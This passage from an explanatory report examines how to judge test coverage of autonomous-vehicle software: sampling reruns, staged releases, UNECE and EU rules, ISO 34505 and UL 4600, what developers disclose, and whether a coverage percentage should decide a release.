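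Repeating every test can be expensive, so a team might rerun a random sample. If one cell now always fails, 300 tests spread at random over 95 equally likely cells have a 96% chance of including it at least once. If that cell fails only half the time, the chance of seeing a failure drops to 79%. The team can do better by giving each cell a minimum number of reruns and adding more in heavily weighted cells.

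A fixed suite also becomes less trustworthy the more often the team uses it to choose between versions. Suppose a team trains 20 candidates, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and runs 100 tests on each. If the results are independent, the top-scoring candidate has a 53% chance of failing at most one test, even though it is no better than the rest. The reviewer should therefore ask for results on tests that the team did not use to choose the version.

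In a staged release, a company gives the new version to a few cars, or restricts it to easy roads, and expands only if the results are good. This works for faults that show up often. If an update causes a dangerous event once in 10,000 kilometres, driving 30,000 kilometres gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A hundred cars, each driving 300 kilometres a day, cover that distance in a day. If the event occurs once in 10 million kilometres, the same cars would need 1,000 days for the same chance of seeing it, and a company that waits a week at each stage will almost certainly expand the release without seeing it.

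The first stage also exposes the public to whatever the earlier tests missed. Staging limits how many people face a new fault, so it is a reasonable addition to regression tests, but it does not justify shortening them.

### What regulators and standards require

The official schemes discussed here mostly require the manufacturer to explain why its tests are sufficient, and an authority or assessor to judge the explanation. None is known to set a numerical coverage threshold.

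The most recent scheme comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving on 24 June 2026. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the same rules were voted on twice, under separate agreements. Countries in a 1958 agreement adopted them with mutual recognition, so a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted to add them to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that under the 1998 agreement, each country then starts its own process to bring some or all of the rules into national law, and can notify the forum if it finds that it cannot.

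The version under the 1958 agreement is UN Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. Reports differ on when it takes effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date roughly one month after adoption, while The Korea Herald quotes the secretary of the responsible working party as expecting January 2027. The later date is more plausible because the 1958 agreement gives countries six months to object to a new regulation.

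UNECE calls its assessment method multi-pillar because it combines several kinds of evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's reading of the draft, lists track tests, real-world tests, simulation and a safety management system that independent auditors check periodically. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case and monitor the vehicles after release. The law firm contrasts this "safety assurance" approach with one based on explicit performance metrics. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the co-chair of the group that drafted the rules similarly told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A fixed coverage percentage would not fit that approach.

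The working group also left a common taxonomy for describing ODDs out of the first versions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists it as a topic for future work, along with safety case requirements and system updates. Until a common taxonomy is adopted, two manufacturers can comply with the same regulation but measure coverage over ODDs that are structured differently.

Since 2022, the European Union has had its own rules for type approval, in which an authority certifies a vehicle model. The manufacturer must test a minimum set of traffic scenarios, generate others to cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations in the ODD, and document how it generated them. Voluntary guidance by Ciuffo and colleagues repeatedly refers to "sufficient coverage" but leaves the approach to the manufacturer, and authorities may accept other methods.

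The EU rules contain one number, an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. It is an example of an acceptance criterion for remaining risk, not for coverage, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify the choice. Ciuffo and colleagues point out that the figure averages over buses, coaches, lorries and cars, so it may not suit a particular service. A reviewer can't convert the limit into a percentage of cells without knowing how often the car meets each cell and how often it fails there.

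The EU has gone further towards a fixed list of test scenarios for automated parking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) removes the limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type for cars that park themselves, and adds required test scenarios. In one, the tester places an object in the car's path in eight positions, where applicable, including behind a curve, in the centre of a parking space, and near the top and bottom of ramps. The car must stop before reaching the object and continue once the tester removes it. Covering all these positions is realistic because the car drives at no more than 30 km/h in a restricted area.

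Even here, the numbers depend on the manufacturer, which selects the relevant scenarios from the list according to the system's ODD and specifies the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A reviewer should ask whether that object is a crawling toddler or a standing adult, since a car could pass in all eight positions with either. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can ask for additional scenarios.

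The French transport ministry's guide *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (DGITM, 2023) explains how to use scenarios but explicitly does not address how to evaluate their completeness.

Among the voluntary standards, ISO 34502 provides a framework for evaluating safety with scenarios, concentrating on reasonably foreseeable situations in which a competent driver could prevent a collision. ISO 34505, which BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025) lists as current, deals with coverage more directly. BSI describes its scope as including methods and criteria for evaluating test cases by frequency, criticality and complexity, and for evaluating coverage of requirements and of the operational domain. A developer could use it to justify a weighting like the one in the example above. If a developer claims that its tests "follow ISO 34505", the reviewer still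 needs to ask which criteria it applied and what the results were.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, in which the developer makes claims about safety, supports each with an argument, and supplies evidence for the argument. The standard does not set pass/fail performance criteria. In a safety case, "95% covered" would be evidence for a narrow claim, such as that the tests represent the operational design domain. The developer would need separate evidence that the car fails rarely enough in the tested cells, that the untested 5% is tolerable, and that the results apply to the version it is releasing. The reviewer should send back an argument that infers acceptable safety from 95% coverage alone.

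Some of these duties continue after approval. According to Ciuffo and colleagues, an EU manufacturer must report crashes with injuries or serious damage without delay, and must report within a month any safety problems that it has to remedy. Every year it must also show that performance on the road is consistent with what it demonstrated before release. An authority can use these reports to check the earlier coverage argument. If crashes keep happening in cells that the developer marked as covered, the runs, the oracle or the simulator failed to reveal a problem.

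### What developers publish

Developers publish little that would let an outsider repeat a coverage calculation. Bonny and colleagues, writing for Nuro in March 2026, present scenario coverage as a way to validate the company's operational design domain (ODD). Their synthetic scene is evidence that the company tries to fill gaps in coverage, but not that its cars drive safely in the scenes it adds. In a job advertisement for a *Senior/Staff Systems Engineer*, Nuro mentions a scenario coverage programme and asks for experience in statistical analysis, preferably Bayesian. This suggests that the company estimates uncertainty as well as counting scenes, although a job advertisement is weak evidence of what the team does.

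An outsider can check the 68 conflict types behind Nuro's SCOUT model for omissions. To check a percentage calculated from them, the outsider would also need the scenes, the number of runs in each, the rejected runs and the software version, which companies normally keep private.

Waabi claims that GUARD achieves higher test coverage and more accurate evaluation than other common industry approaches. An outsider would need the same system, ODD and tests to verify the comparison. Applied Intuition, which sells testing software, acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on common coverage metrics, and proposes measuring "domain coverage" directly on the ODD.

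Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Recordings can identify people, and a full list of weak spots would help competitors and perhaps attackers. An approval authority or independent assessor can examine such material in confidence, choose some cells without warning and watch the developer run them. The public can then rely on the assessor's account if the assessor reports how many cells it checked and what it found.

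### Whether a percentage should decide a release

Supporters of a coverage threshold argue that somebody has to decide when testing is sufficient, and that without a target agreed in advance, a team with a deadline can call almost any amount of testing enough. They also argue that a target makes the team list what to test and look for what is missing. Viswanadha (2025) argues in *Closing the Gaps*, published by Applied Intuition, that measuring ODD coverage helps developers find untested conditions and make the case that a system is ready.

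A more ambitious argument is that high coverage also gives confidence about scenarios outside the list. *Certification of AVs* (Balcombe, 2020), a presentation on approving automated vehicles, includes the expectation that a system with sufficient coverage of known scenarios would react effectively in unknown ones. This is the uniformity hypothesis again, and the autopilots' inconsistency is evidence against relying on it for learned systems.

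Critics reply that a team can reach a threshold by changing the list of cells. Suppose the five uncovered cells are night-time versions of cells the team has tested by day. Merging each pair into one "day or night" cell leaves 95 cells, all covered, and raises the score from 95% to 100% without another test. Narrowing the ODD can have the same effect.

A threshold can also reject the better suite. If Suite A missed one more cell of average weight, it would cover 94% of cells and 99% of severity-weighted exposure. A rule that requires 95% cell coverage would reject it and accept Suite B, which misses 20% of the weighted exposure.

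There is also no well-supported value for the threshold. De Gelder and colleagues leave suitable values to future work and say the values may depend on the tags, the scenario categories and the required number of examples. They note that 100% is not always practical or necessary, since some combinations hardly ever occur, such as a cut-in on a single-lane road. In the seeded-fault experiments with situation coverage, there was at most a modest connection between higher coverage and finding more faults, so the results don't justify choosing 95% over 90%.

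The criticisms apply more strongly to using a percentage as a reason to release than as a reason to wait. If a team freezes its list before testing and agrees that certain cells must each pass 300 valid runs, an empty cell among them is a sound reason to delay, whatever the overall score. The team can set lower requirements for mild cells and ask a named person to justify each remaining gap.

Another option is to base the decision on failure rates instead of coverage. Verdict describes a patent for a method that measures how often a system fails in each scenario category, applies those rates to the conditions in a planned deployment region, and checks whether the result meets a minimum standard. Suppose a car fails in 2% of encounters with roadworks and 0.1% of all other encounters. In a city where roadworks make up 1% of encounters, it fails in about 0.12% overall. Where they make up 10%,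 it fails in 0.29%, so the same test results could justify a release in one city and not in the other. The calculation requires reasonably precise failure rates, which ten runs per category would not provide.

With any of these rules, the reviewer should ask for a statement detailed enough to check, such as "Version 4.2 passed all 300 valid runs in each of 95 cells, on a list frozen on 1 March. The five untested cells account for 0.1% of severity-weighted exposure, and the ODD excludes two of them." The reviewer can then ask to see the five cells and check that the car can recognise the two excluded conditions when it meets them.
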